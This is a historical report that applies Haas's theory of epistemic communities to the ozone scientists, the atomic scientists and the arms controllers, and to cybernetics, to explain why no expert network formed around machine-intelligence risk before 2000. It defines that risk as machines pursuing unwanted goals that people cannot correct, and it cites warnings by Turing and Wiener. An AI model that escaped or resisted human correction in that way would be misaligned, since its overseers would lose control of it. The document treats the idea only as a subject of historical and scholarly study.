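# Why no expert community formed around machine-intelligence risk before 2000, and when one did

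## What an epistemic community is and how to recognise one

Machine-intelligence risk is the danger that very capable machines will pursue goals people do not want, and that people will be unable to correct them. The prominent mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good each put forward a version of this idea between 1951 and 1965, but no organised network of experts took it up during the rest of the century. Such networks did form around other technical dangers of the period, including nuclear war and ozone depletion. Political scientists call a network like this an epistemic community. Their work helps identify what was missing around machine-intelligence risk and when it arrived.

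### Haas's definition

The term "epistemic community" comes from sociology, where Burkart Holzner first used it in 1968, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013). The definition in general use comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas wanted to know how governments come to cooperate on technical problems when they are unsure even of their own interests, and he argued that the experts they turned to were part of the answer.

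Members of an epistemic community must first be recognised as experts. Haas defines such a community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose members also have an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy in that domain. The recognition has to come from outside. Training, prestige and a reputation in a field that society or its leaders value give experts access to decision makers, and a person can be right about a danger without having any of them. Haas cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg for the view that scientists' influence often extends beyond the areas in which they trained. The members need not be natural scientists or come from a single discipline.

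Haas then lists four things that the members have in common.

1. Shared normative beliefs: common values that give the members a reason to act.
2. Shared causal beliefs: a common account of what produces the central problems of their domain, from which they work out how possible policies would lead to the outcomes they want. An account of the harm with no account of what anyone could do about it is only half of this.
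3. Shared validity standards: common tests, set by the members themselves, for weighing and accepting knowledge in their field. Outsiders may see that such tests exist without being able to apply them.
4. A common policy enterprise: a set of practices through which the members direct their professional competence at certain problems, presumably because they believe that human welfare will improve as a result.

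Haas uses "knowledge" to mean accepted belief, which can change and may not be correct, even if it has passed the members' own tests. Claire Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000) describes these tests as debate, re-testing and peer review, and calls the resulting agreement the linchpin of a community's authority.

It is less clear which criterion matters most. Dunlop reads Haas as treating causal beliefs and validity standards as essential, since a group that lost either would stop being an authoritative voice. Haas himself, in his closing pages, singles out causal and normative beliefs, arguing that any knowledge-based group may share validity standards and a policy enterprise. The two readings agree only on causal beliefs. An example in Cross supports giving those great weight. Nobody needed persuading that cholera was bad, but for much of the nineteenth century scientists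 could not agree whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it. Governments could enact international sanitary guidelines only after scientists reached a consensus in the late 1890s.

### Interest groups, professions and bureaucracies

Many groups bring knowledge or conviction to politics without being epistemic communities. Haas tells them apart with two grids, which combine into one table.

| Kind of group | Normative beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Policy enterprise |
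|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Common |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Common |
| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | None in common |
| Coalition of bureaucrats | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Common |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | None in common |

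Economists as a whole are a profession. They share methods and a body of knowledge but disagree about what to do with it. Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community, because they bring common values to a concrete set of projects. A government agency works largely to preserve its mission and budget. Members of an epistemic community may take posts in the agency and use its influence, but they bring their beliefs with them and would presumably keep those beliefs after leaving.

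From outside, epistemic communities are hardest to distinguish from interest groups, since both press for policies in the name of values. Haas proposes to tell them apart by how they would respond to anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, one of the cases in the special issue, the cetologists (scientists who study whales) formed the epistemic community, and on Haas's account both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalist lobby stood outside it. A discovery about whale numbers could have changed the cetologists' advice, but it probably wouldn't have changed the positions of the other two groups.

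The withdrawal test depends on what people would do in circumstances that may never arise, so a historian has to look for substitute evidence. One is experts sticking to a finding to their own disadvantage. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. The test also cannot be applied to a group unless its causal beliefs are definite enough for some observation to contradict them. This is a difficulty for anyone who studies warnings about machines that nobody has yet built.

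### Uncertainty, interpretation and institutions

Haas describes how expertise reaches policy as a sequence of three dynamics, beginning with uncertainty. Decision makers do not understand how a problem works, or its outcome depends on what other states choose. They need an account of the physical or social processes involved and of what would follow from acting on them, which neither raw data nor a guess at a rival's intentions can provide.

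The experts' role is to interpret, by explaining what causes what and how one issue affects another. Sometimes they also tell a government where its interest lies, or narrow the list of policies it will consider. Their advice also conveys their wider outlook.

An epistemic community becomes institutionalised when its members take up positions in ministries, regulatory bodies and international secretariats. Their views then become part of how those bodies work, and can outlast the circumstances that first brought the experts in.

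Decision makers often do not notice the limits of their understanding, and Haas observes that it frequently takes a crisis or shock to overcome habit and make them seek help. Experts can cause the shock themselves, when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and politicians. Scholars disagree about what leaders do next. Those who draw on organisation theory expect leaders to defer to whoever gives credible technical advice, while those trained in political science expect them to take only the advice that serves ends they already have. Haas allows for both, and adds that after a shock, leaders may not know which course would serve them.

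Cross thinks Haas and others have overstated the importance of shocks. In Cross's view, uncertainty is normal in international affairs, and expert communities work on policy all the time. A crisis may improve their chances of being consulted without improving their chances of prevailing. Cross also notes that a group may have to establish itself before a crisis to have a legitimate voice during one. Shocks are therefore a poor explanation of how these communities form. If no experts are prepared when a startling event occurs, it may lead to a commission of inquiry or a few months of newspaper articles but leave no network behind.

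### The ozone layer: a community that met every criterion

The group that campaigned to protect the ozone layer met all the criteria. UCLouvain's chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, based on Haas, names fourteen people, including the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina at the University of California, Irvine, the meteorologist Paul Crutzen at a Max Planck institute in Germany and the physicist Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. It also lists officials such as Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. Haas writes that the community based its claim to authority on atmospheric science, a field in which the scientists' standing was not in doubt.

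The causal belief was a hypothesis that Rowland and Molina published in 1974. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift intact into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The remedy that follows is to release less of the gas. As Dunlop points out in a reply to Toke, the community committed itself to the hypothesis and urged it on governments before anyone had confirmed it, because its members firmly agreed.

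The members' normative belief shows in their argument that if the United States waited for proof of depletion, the damage done in the meantime could be irreversible. Chemistry alone cannot settle how much unproved danger is too much, so they were making a shared value judgement.

The most telling evidence for the validity standards comes from industry. Haas reports that atmospheric scientists who worked for a corporation held to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. They still applied the tests of their field.

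The policy enterprise is the easiest criterion to document. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), members gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them develop international, domestic and industry policies. A shock also came from inside the community in 1985, when Farman and two colleagues reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs.

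The close fit deserves caution because the same person wrote the definition and the case study. Dunlop names Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) as a rare attempt to test the idea rigorously on the same treaty. Litfin complained that work on epistemic communities neglects how often scientific information merely rationalises existing conflicts. The case shows that one group can meet all four criteria, but it doesn't establish how much the group contributed to the treaty.

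### Finding the members

Haas calls the research techniques "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members, establishes their normative and causal beliefs, traces their activities and shows where they influenced decision makers. The researcher then looks for credible outcomes that the group's influence ruled out, and for other explanations of what the decision makers did. Members tend to appear on lists of delegates to intergovernmental meetings, or among the people who draft background reports and brief diplomats. Evidence of their beliefs comes from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews. Where a field uses formal models, Haas suggests a sharper check, which is to see whether the models of two supposed members contain the same key variables and equations. He also asks for comparison with countries where no community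 was active, and with the years before and after one was active.

In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works from 54 disciplines that cite Haas's article, and reported that scholars still rarely use the fourfold test to identify a community. Most authors use the term "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice.

Demortain (2017), in *Experts and the production of international policy knowledge*, takes this doubt further, arguing that the people who carry knowledge into international politics are at best a network, because they often hold several roles at once and come from several disciplines. In Demortain's view, "community" is either a category that the analyst imposes or the result of the experts' own effort to look united. The ozone list, with its diplomats and administrators, is open to that objection. But Haas does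 not count everyone who helps as a member. In the case of government efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, Haas excluded several groups of natural scientists who had allied themselves with an epistemic community of ecologists, because they shared only some of its beliefs. Demortain's objection means that a claim that a community exists needs evidence of meetings, letters and joint work, not just similar opinions printed in different places by people who may never have met.

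### What has to happen before a community exists

Haas built the theory to explain how experts influence governments. He says much less about how a community forms, and Dunlop's handbook chapter still lists that question among those that need research. The conditions of formation have to be inferred from passing remarks.

Demand is the condition Haas states most directly. He writes that as decision makers begin to want a certain kind of information, networks of specialists who can provide it "emerge and proliferate". Officials have to see a problem as theirs before they can feel uncertain about it. A government that thinks of computers as calculating equipment has no reason to ask who understands the goals computers might develop.

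Experts of some kind must also be available. Haas reports that the US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Warnings about machines attracted no organised following in those decades, but this growth makes general official indifference to science a poor explanation.

Would-be members need places to meet. Ideas spread through conferences, journals, research collaboration and informal contact, and Haas adds that these ties let members compare information, find moral support for beliefs that are "sometimes socially and politically marginalized", and keep one another from recanting. This may be the most important condition for an unpopular idea, because a lone author can drop it without consequence or move on to other work.

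Dunlop's chapter finds that epistemic communities come together in two ways. Some form by themselves in the research world and respond when governments call on them. Others are created by decision makers who pick the members, as the US government at first did with the arms control experts whom Emanuel Adler studied. An institution can also empower an existing group. Haas's *Do regimes matter?* (1989) describes how the Mediterranean Action Plan, an agreement to reduce pollution, did this for a group of experts who then redirected their own governments towards new objectives. Cross thinks the way experts are brought together has little effect on what follows, since they become an epistemic community only on their own initiative.

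All of this rests on cases in which a community formed, most of which had some success. Dunlop calls the Mediterranean case an extreme example of what experts can achieve. The conditions found in successes may also be common in failures, and testing this requires looking at a subject on which able people issued warnings but no community formed.

### Strong and weak communities

Cross's main revision is to treat epistemic communities as a matter of degree. Earlier authors asked whether one existed. Cross asks how strong it is, and offers the hypothesis that internal cohesion goes a long way to decide this: experts who speak with one voice persuade more. Behind cohesion lies professionalism, which Cross measures in four ways:

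- how competitive the selection of members is, and how rigorous their training;
- how often they meet, and how well, with small informal meetings counting for a good deal;
- whether they share professional norms, including norms for reaching agreement;
- whether they have a common culture, in the sense of a purpose and identity of their own.

None of these has a minimum score, and a community can be weak on one and strong on the rest. Cross's examples come largely from the European Union. When their capitals send instructions that would break an existing consensus, senior military officers there often stay away from the meeting and let a deputy read the instructions out. Their cohesion is impressive, but governments had already appointed them to meet, so we may not learn much from them about scattered academics.

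Cross also holds that knowledge need not be scientific or proven to support an epistemic community, so long as society recognises it. Generals, diplomats, judges and clergy can therefore qualify. The arms control experts reasoned about a nuclear war that had never happened. By this standard, the fact that machine-intelligence risk was hypothetical did not rule out a community in 1950 or later, though it must have made recognition harder to win. Cross excludes campaigners for a free Tibet because they are motivated by a moral imperative rather than professional expertise.

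Drawing on a survey by the political scientist Anthony Zito, Cross also summarises five conditions that other scholars have found affect when such communities persuade. *Scope conditions* are met when the issue is new or complex, or when decision makers are unhappy with past policy. *Political opportunity structure* covers access to the top decision makers and the ability to anticipate what other actors will do. The *phase in the policy process* matters because experts are better at setting the terms of an early debate than at swaying the final decision. *Coalition building* is easier when rival networks are less cohesive and when members share high professional status. *Policy field coherence* is greatest where respected quantitative data exist, where the subject is a natural rather than social system, and where the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.

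These five are conditions for influence, and a community could exist without meeting any of them. In the study of machine-intelligence risk, it is easy to mistake a community without influence for the lack of a community, because either could explain an absence of laws or official reports.

### A scale for each period, and the belief that counts

For each period, this report rates each of Haas's criteria, and the recognised expertise that comes before them, as absent, held by individuals, or shared by a network. A yes-or-no verdict would be "no" for most of the twentieth century, and would not distinguish a decade in which nobody held a belief from one in which several famous people held it separately.

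"Absent" means that no one with a plausible claim to expertise expressed the belief or followed the practice. "Held by individuals" means that one or more did, with no sign of a common effort beyond a pair of collaborators. "Shared by a network" requires evidence of contact as well as agreement, such as meetings, joint statements, a journal or institute, or work that builds on other members' work. The causal belief about CFCs was held by individuals when Rowland and Molina published in 1974, and shared by a network by the time of the Montreal Protocol. The four criteria may be met at different times, and an epistemic community exists once a network has recognised expertise and shares all of them. Cross's measures then indicate how strong it is.

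The scale is useful only if it is applied to the same belief throughout. A warning counts as one about machine-intelligence risk only if it contains both parts of the definition: the machine pursues ends that people do not want, and people cannot correct it. The machine need not be conscious or hostile. A machine that follows its instructions exactly but produces results nobody intended qualifies if its makers can no longer stop it or change its course. The harm need not amount to human extinction, though many later authors have feared that.

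Many serious worries about computers fall outside machine-intelligence risk. A perfectly obedient machine can put people out of work, and the loss of privacy comes from what the owners of the data choose to do. An ordinary software failure can kill, as when a faulty program gives a false warning of attack, but engineers can find and repair the fault without the program working to stop them. Stories about rebellious robots show that the public knew the idea, but not that experts believed it. A forecast that machines will one day surpass human intelligence doesn't count either if the forecaster expects them to remain obedient, because it is then a claim only about capability.

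## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1972: a community that did form

Like the people who first warned about thinking machines in the same decade, the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared what might come of their own research. But the atomic scientists had a national organisation within three months of the bombing of Hiroshima. Their movement had all but collapsed by 1950. Later in the 1950s, a second network of scientists and military strategists took up the narrower aim of limiting nuclear arms. Its members can claim some credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, though how much is disputed.

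### From the Chicago laboratory to Washington

Scientists on the Manhattan Project began discussing the bomb's consequences before it was built. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos, the project's weapons design laboratory in New Mexico. As von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*, Bohr immediately began to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union, and his long discussions with colleagues spread that worry through the project. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the reactors that made plutonium, scientists were discussing from 1944 onward how nuclear energy would affect society, according to John Simpson, a young physicist there whose recollections appear in CERN Courier.

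In May 1945 the Chicago laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, let the physicist James Franck organise a study of the bomb's social and political implications. Franck had worked on Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the resulting Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945. The other signatories included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Von Hippel counts seven signatories. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives seventy, a number that probably comes from the petition against bombing Japan that Szilard circulated a month later.

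Franck and his colleagues reasoned that the only real secret of the bomb was that it worked. A surprise attack on Japan would reveal this and make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations, but only if an agreement on international control looked likely. Otherwise it should keep the bomb hidden, so that other countries would have to guess whether such a weapon was possible. A committee under the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked four senior scientists the narrower question of whether any demonstration could do as much to make Japan surrender as bombing its cities. Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence answered that they could not think of one. Von Hippel objects that the committee never asked what the Soviet Union would conclude from the attack.

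After Hiroshima, scientists founded associations at Chicago, at Los Alamos, at the uranium enrichment site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Radiation Laboratory, the centre of wartime radar work. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, calls their membership difficult to estimate and can point only to an Oak Ridge petition that reportedly had more than a hundred signatures. For two months the associations said little in public, at the War Department's request.

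The atomic scientists broke their silence over the May–Johnson Bill, which the War Department released on 3 October 1945. It would have placed atomic research under a part-time commission with two full-time administrators. Breaking its secrecy rules would have carried up to ten years in prison, or thirty for anyone who passed on information intending to endanger the country. Drueding points out that the bill neither required nor barred military officers in the top posts, but many of the scientists expected officers to fill them. They also disliked that the bill made no allowance for a future international agreement and treated atomic energy almost entirely as a weapon.

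Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago around 9 October, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago, wrote home that his confidence in the senior men was shaken. By 15 October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel, and by the end of the month people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists. Of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older.

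The House committee had closed its hearings on the bill after one day, having heard only from the Secretary of War; General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project; and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Protests from the new associations led the committee to reopen the hearings for another day, with Szilard and Anderson among the witnesses. By December the bill had almost no chance of passing. Senator Brian McMahon sponsored an alternative that gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress amended it in response to growing fears about security, and it became law in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act.

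The scientists cared more about international control but had less success with it. In March 1946 a State Department committee produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, drafted mainly by Oppenheimer, and in June Bernard Baruch presented a version of its plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, the United States would hand its bomb production to an international authority, and no other country would be allowed to make bombs. The Soviet Union wanted its own weapons before it accepted any such plan, and after a few years the negotiators declared a deadlock.

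Meanwhile the movement tried to educate the public. Its members lectured and broadcast, published a book of essays, *One World or None*, and wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose founding editor was Rabinowitch. In May 1946 the *Bulletin* printed the declassified Franck Report. But public interest declined once Congress had settled the domestic question, and many of the scientists went back to research and teaching. From 1947, scientists who had been politically active had trouble getting security clearances. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation, confessed to passing on the design of the Nagasaki weapon. The Federation survived, under FBI scrutiny, but did not recover until 1970.

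The scientists' next lasting institution was international. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, endorsed by Albert Einstein, that called on scientists of all countries to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which gave the Pugwash Conferences their name. Their first secretary general was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project.

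### How the movement of 1945 and 1946 scores

Whether the young atomic scientists had recognised expertise depends on who was judging. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them, but James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, was not. In the spring of 1945 Szilard called on Byrnes and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) quotes Byrnes as noting that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression". Nobody doubted that Szilard understood chain reactions, but Byrnes and officials like him thought this knowledge gave him no standing on what to do with a bomb. By the end of 1945 the scientists had a network with recognised expertise in nuclear physics, and part of Congress treated them as experts on policy too.

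The atomic scientists shared an unusually definite causal belief about both the danger and its remedy. They held that scientists in any capable country could repeat the discoveries, so the American monopoly would be short and only international control could prevent an arms race. A Soviet failure to build a bomb could have proved them wrong. The Soviet test of 1949 confirmed their main point, though Fuchs's espionage makes it poor evidence of how quickly another country could have built a bomb alone.

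Members expressed their normative beliefs clearly in their writing. They thought that an arms race would be a catastrophe, that secrecy would damage both science and democracy, and that they had a duty to speak because they had made the weapon. The Federation of American Scientists aimed to promote policies that would bring "the benefits of science to the general welfare". Some of these concerns were older than the bomb. The American Association of Scientific Workers and similar groups had taken up social causes in the 1930s, but attracted far fewer followers.

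The community was weakest on validity standards. Its members agreed on how to check a claim about fission, but they had no comparable way to check whether a surprise attack would start an arms race or whether a civilian board would keep research free. Drueding finds that they claimed expert authority over both kinds of question without separating them. Compton wanted them to speak about administration only as citizens. Szilard, by contrast, thought political problems would be solved faster if people argued about them as scientists argue about physics. This was a hope about method, and it is hard to see what result it would have ruled out. In the late 1940s, amid widespread accusations of communism, the movement used internal memos to tell members to separate their political opinions from scientific fact, which was roughly what Compton had asked for.

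The network's policy enterprise was obvious from its Washington office, testimony and journal. By early 1946, then, it had the prerequisite expertise and met all four criteria for an epistemic community, though its validity standards covered only part of what it was telling Congress. By Cross's measures, it was not a strong one. The laboratory leaders, who had influence with the government, mostly stayed outside it, and its cohesion did not last. The Federation's account draws on a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who traced the first major schism among the scientists to the secret debate of 1949 and 1950 over the hydrogen bomb. Government advisers who accepted a limited nuclear arsenal hoped that holding back on the hydrogen bomb would show the Soviet Union that America sincerely wanted to end the arms race. Edward Teller and Lawrence wanted the bomb built because they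 thought the race was unavoidable until the two countries settled their political differences.

### Adler's arms controllers

The network that Emanuel Adler studied had a different theory and more allies in government. In *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same special issue as Haas's definition, Adler (1992) argues that an epistemic community in the United States developed the idea of nuclear arms control, that the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union and took legal form in the treaty of 1972. Because nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, leaders' expectations about one rested on abstract models. The people who could build those models therefore had an influence that experts on conventional warfare did not.

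Some of these people were physicists and engineers who had worked in the wartime laboratories, experience that long remained a useful qualification for a science adviser. Others were economists and mathematicians, many with ties to RAND, a research institute in California that worked for the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, studied how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling applied game theory to bargaining between enemies.

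Their central idea was stability. If one country can destroy the other's bombers and missiles in a first strike, both have a reason to fire early in a crisis, the first to exploit its advantage and the second to use its weapons before it loses them. The danger is lower when each side knows that enough of the other's forces would survive to retaliate, so two enemies have a common interest in protecting each other's ability to strike back. This also means that a country can make war more likely by defending its own cities, because the defense threatens to block the other side's retaliation and gives that side a motive to build more missiles. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, most senior officers found this odd, since it seemed to imply that America should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor defend its own population.

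Writers in the *Bulletin* had been moving in this direction for years. Szilard appealed there in 1949 for "a truce not a peace", and by 1956 contributors were discussing how to design a stable deterrent. The theory itself dates from about 1958 to 1960. In autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and the book version sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

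By then members also held official posts. President Eisenhower's first Science Advisory Committee had eighteen members, among them the physicists Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and Herbert York and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner had directed the staff of an earlier government study of defence against nuclear attack, and through that work became convinced that no defence could protect the American people. This is the sort of evidence Haas's withdrawal test requires, because Wiesner changed his position when the analysis contradicted it.

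Adler describes the community as an aggregation of factions with common rivals. Those rivals were people who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won on one side, and the peace movement and advocates of world government on the other. Scientists who would have preferred disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure, while many strategists wanted deterrence to work better. Adler uses the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs. The factions arguably shared a causal belief and a policy programme, but on values they agreed only that nuclear war must be avoided. If Haas's first criterion demands more agreement on values than that, the best-known nuclear example of an epistemic community barely meets it.

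The technical approach took most of a decade to spread to the Soviet Union. Early in the 1960s, RAND analysts saw no interest in it among Soviet military planners. American scientists pressed it on their Soviet counterparts at the Pugwash meetings. At the 1964 meeting in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. From 1965 the Harvard chemist Paul Doty ran a smaller Soviet-American study group, which met for ten years.

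In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy missiles to intercept incoming warheads, against the advice of science advisers who said that the Soviet Union could easily fool the system and would build more weapons in response. The interceptors carried large nuclear warheads themselves, and residents protested when the Defense Department planned to put them in the suburbs of big cities. In March 1968 Bethe and another government adviser, Richard Garwin, explained in *Scientific American* how decoys could defeat the radars, which gave senators with angry constituents a technical case to cite. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie, and the Nixon administration decided to trade the system away. The 1972 treaty and a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site and 100 interceptors.

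### How much influence the scientists had

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, reviewed by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that the only dependable way to influence a decision is to be the person who makes it, and that prestige, expertise, access and good arguments are not enough. Bohr had all four in 1944. Roosevelt told him that he agreed about approaching the Soviets, but a month later Roosevelt and Churchill secretly resolved to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. In 1945 Szilard failed to win over Oppenheimer, and the petition to Truman may never have reached him.

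These episodes count against the idea that eminent scientists get their way, but they are weaker evidence about epistemic communities, because Bohr and Szilard acted before one existed. Palladium's article, which is just as sceptical about Szilard's wartime efforts, attributes the failure partly to poor organisation, since Szilard could get colleagues to sign petitions but had no strong backing. It adds that he had more success after the war, when he helped found the Federation, the *Bulletin* and other bodies. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the report's thesis, that people who want influence need a good model of the institutions they deal with, and agrees with a reader's suggestion that scientists succeed more often when their conclusions suit the government. That would help explain why the same movement won on civilian control and lost on international control within a few years.

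The clearest evidence of the scientists' influence in the early period is the fight over the May–Johnson Bill, which they helped to block. A committee had been ready to finish with the bill after one day of favorable testimony. But the victory was limited, because civilians rather than scientists got control of atomic energy, as Palladium's article stresses, and the arms race went ahead.

There is a stronger case that the later network's ideas shaped the agreement the two governments reached than that they were the reason the governments wanted one. Shortly before his death in 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, drafted a report that credited the treaty and other agreements to the informal talks between scientists. Von Hippel cites it from the Russian archives. The report is valuable as a Soviet account, though Millionshchikov had organised the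 Soviet side of Doty's group and had reason to think well of it. Adler lists several other reasons the Soviet leaders had to sign. For instance, they wanted to lock in equality and save money, and they believed the Americans were ahead in technology.

More recently, the historian Benjamin Wilson has disputed the arms controllers' independence. In *Strange Stability* (2025), he argues that the advisers "wore a progressive face" while protecting existing arrangements and shutting out more radical change (quoted in Harvard Gazette, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, 2025). According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects. Matias, in a reader's account of the book, highlights Wilson's phrase "development without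 deployment", a doctrine under which experts could oppose putting a weapon into service and still favour funding research on it.

Wilson's most awkward example is the *Scientific American* article. According to Wilson, Bethe and Garwin first submitted a draft that supported the weapon and turned against it under heavy guidance from the magazine's editors, while both held contracts with weapons makers. This account challenges the view that the article shows two insiders following the evidence to an unwelcome conclusion.

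This damages the reputations of the two men more than it damages Adler's argument. Ruina and Gell-Mann had argued at Pugwash in 1964 that missile defence would feed the arms race, and Johnson's advisers had raised the same objection before the decision of 1967, so it did not start with the magazine. Adler also never claims that the community stood apart from the state, since on his account the government selected its ideas. But Wilson seriously weakens the distinction between an epistemic community and an interest group. If members' incomes depended on continuous military research, their support for it is no evidence of what they believed, and Haas's withdrawal test becomes very hard to apply. The case remains good evidence that experts on a hypothetical catastrophe can form a network and supply governments with a theory, but it is much weaker evidence that such experts will be disinterested.

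### What brought the network together

The Manhattan Project had gathered the scientists at a few sites, where they could argue about the consequences of their work every day and call a meeting for the same evening. Shared grievances also helped them organize. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had worked under strict rules against sharing information between groups, opposed the May–Johnson Bill more fiercely than those at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had let cleared staff talk freely. Norbert Wiener, by contrast, protested alone when he refused military work after the war, with no laboratory of like-minded colleagues to support him.

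The atomic scientists could also point to a weapon that the public had seen work. The Chicago group had set out the main points of its case by June 1945, but only a few people inside the project could read it. Hiroshima removed any doubt that the danger was real. In Drueding's account, it also turned the private concerns of a few people into widespread public concern, and most of the associations formed in the weeks after the bombing.

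The bill gave the scientists a task and a deadline. They had kept quiet for two months before its release, but formed a national federation within 28 days of it. The bill also forced them to agree on a common position, which general anxiety about the atomic age had not done. The movement lost momentum after the Atomic Energy Act, which suggests that a community held together by one piece of legislation needs another cause soon afterwards.

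Finally, some officials knew that they needed advice. Byrnes did not think he needed any in the spring of 1945, and Szilard's eminence did not change his mind. A few months later, Congress had to legislate on a technology that few of its members understood, and they invited the young physicists to advise them. Eisenhower, who once said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", gave their successors an advisory committee in the White House.

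## Cybernetics, 1946 to 1964: warnings without a network

In March 1946, while the atomic scientists were lobbying Congress, another group of researchers met in New York to compare brains with computing machines. Wiener later called their subject cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Over the next ten years its leading figures in the United States and Britain met often and followed each other's work. Turing and Wiener, who both belonged to these circles, warned in public that machines might one day escape human control. Their colleagues built no organisation around the idea and seem hardly to have discussed it.

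### The Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, an American medical charity, paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them all. *The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, lists 21 core members at the first meeting. They included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Walter Pitts and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, along with many psychologists and psychiatrists.

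Von Neumann had helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and still advised the government on weapons. Jerome Wiesner, who later became one of Adler's arms controllers, attended as a guest in 1952. The cyberneticians could therefore learn from people they knew how scientists could deal with a government over a dangerous technology, but they disagreed about such dealings. According to the artist Suzanne Treister's page *Macy Conferences Attendees*, some had worked on nuclear weapons while others came to refuse military money.

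At the first conference, von Neumann described the state of digital computers, the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described what was known about nerve cells, and Wiener spoke about machines that regulate themselves. Later meetings covered memory, neurosis, language, humour and communication among army ants. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the discussions by topic, counting each talk and its debate as one unit. By his count, 17 dealt with whether a logic machine is a good model of both brain and computer, 11 with human and social communication, and at most five with robots. He has no category for the dangers of machines.

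The subject comes up once in the American Society for Cybernetics summary. In March 1951 the psychologist Alex Bavelas described experiments on small groups, and the discussion moved through game theory and extrasensory perception to "anxiety about automatic machines". Wiener and von Neumann had stopped attending by then. Nobody published proceedings of the first five conferences, so a few remarks on the subject may have gone unrecorded, but a regular agenda item would probably have left more evidence.

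The group also took little interest in ethics or policy. The philosopher F. S. C. Northrop suggested at the first meeting that science could provide a basis for ethics, got little response, and rarely spoke again. Wiener and von Neumann expected their theories to be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended.

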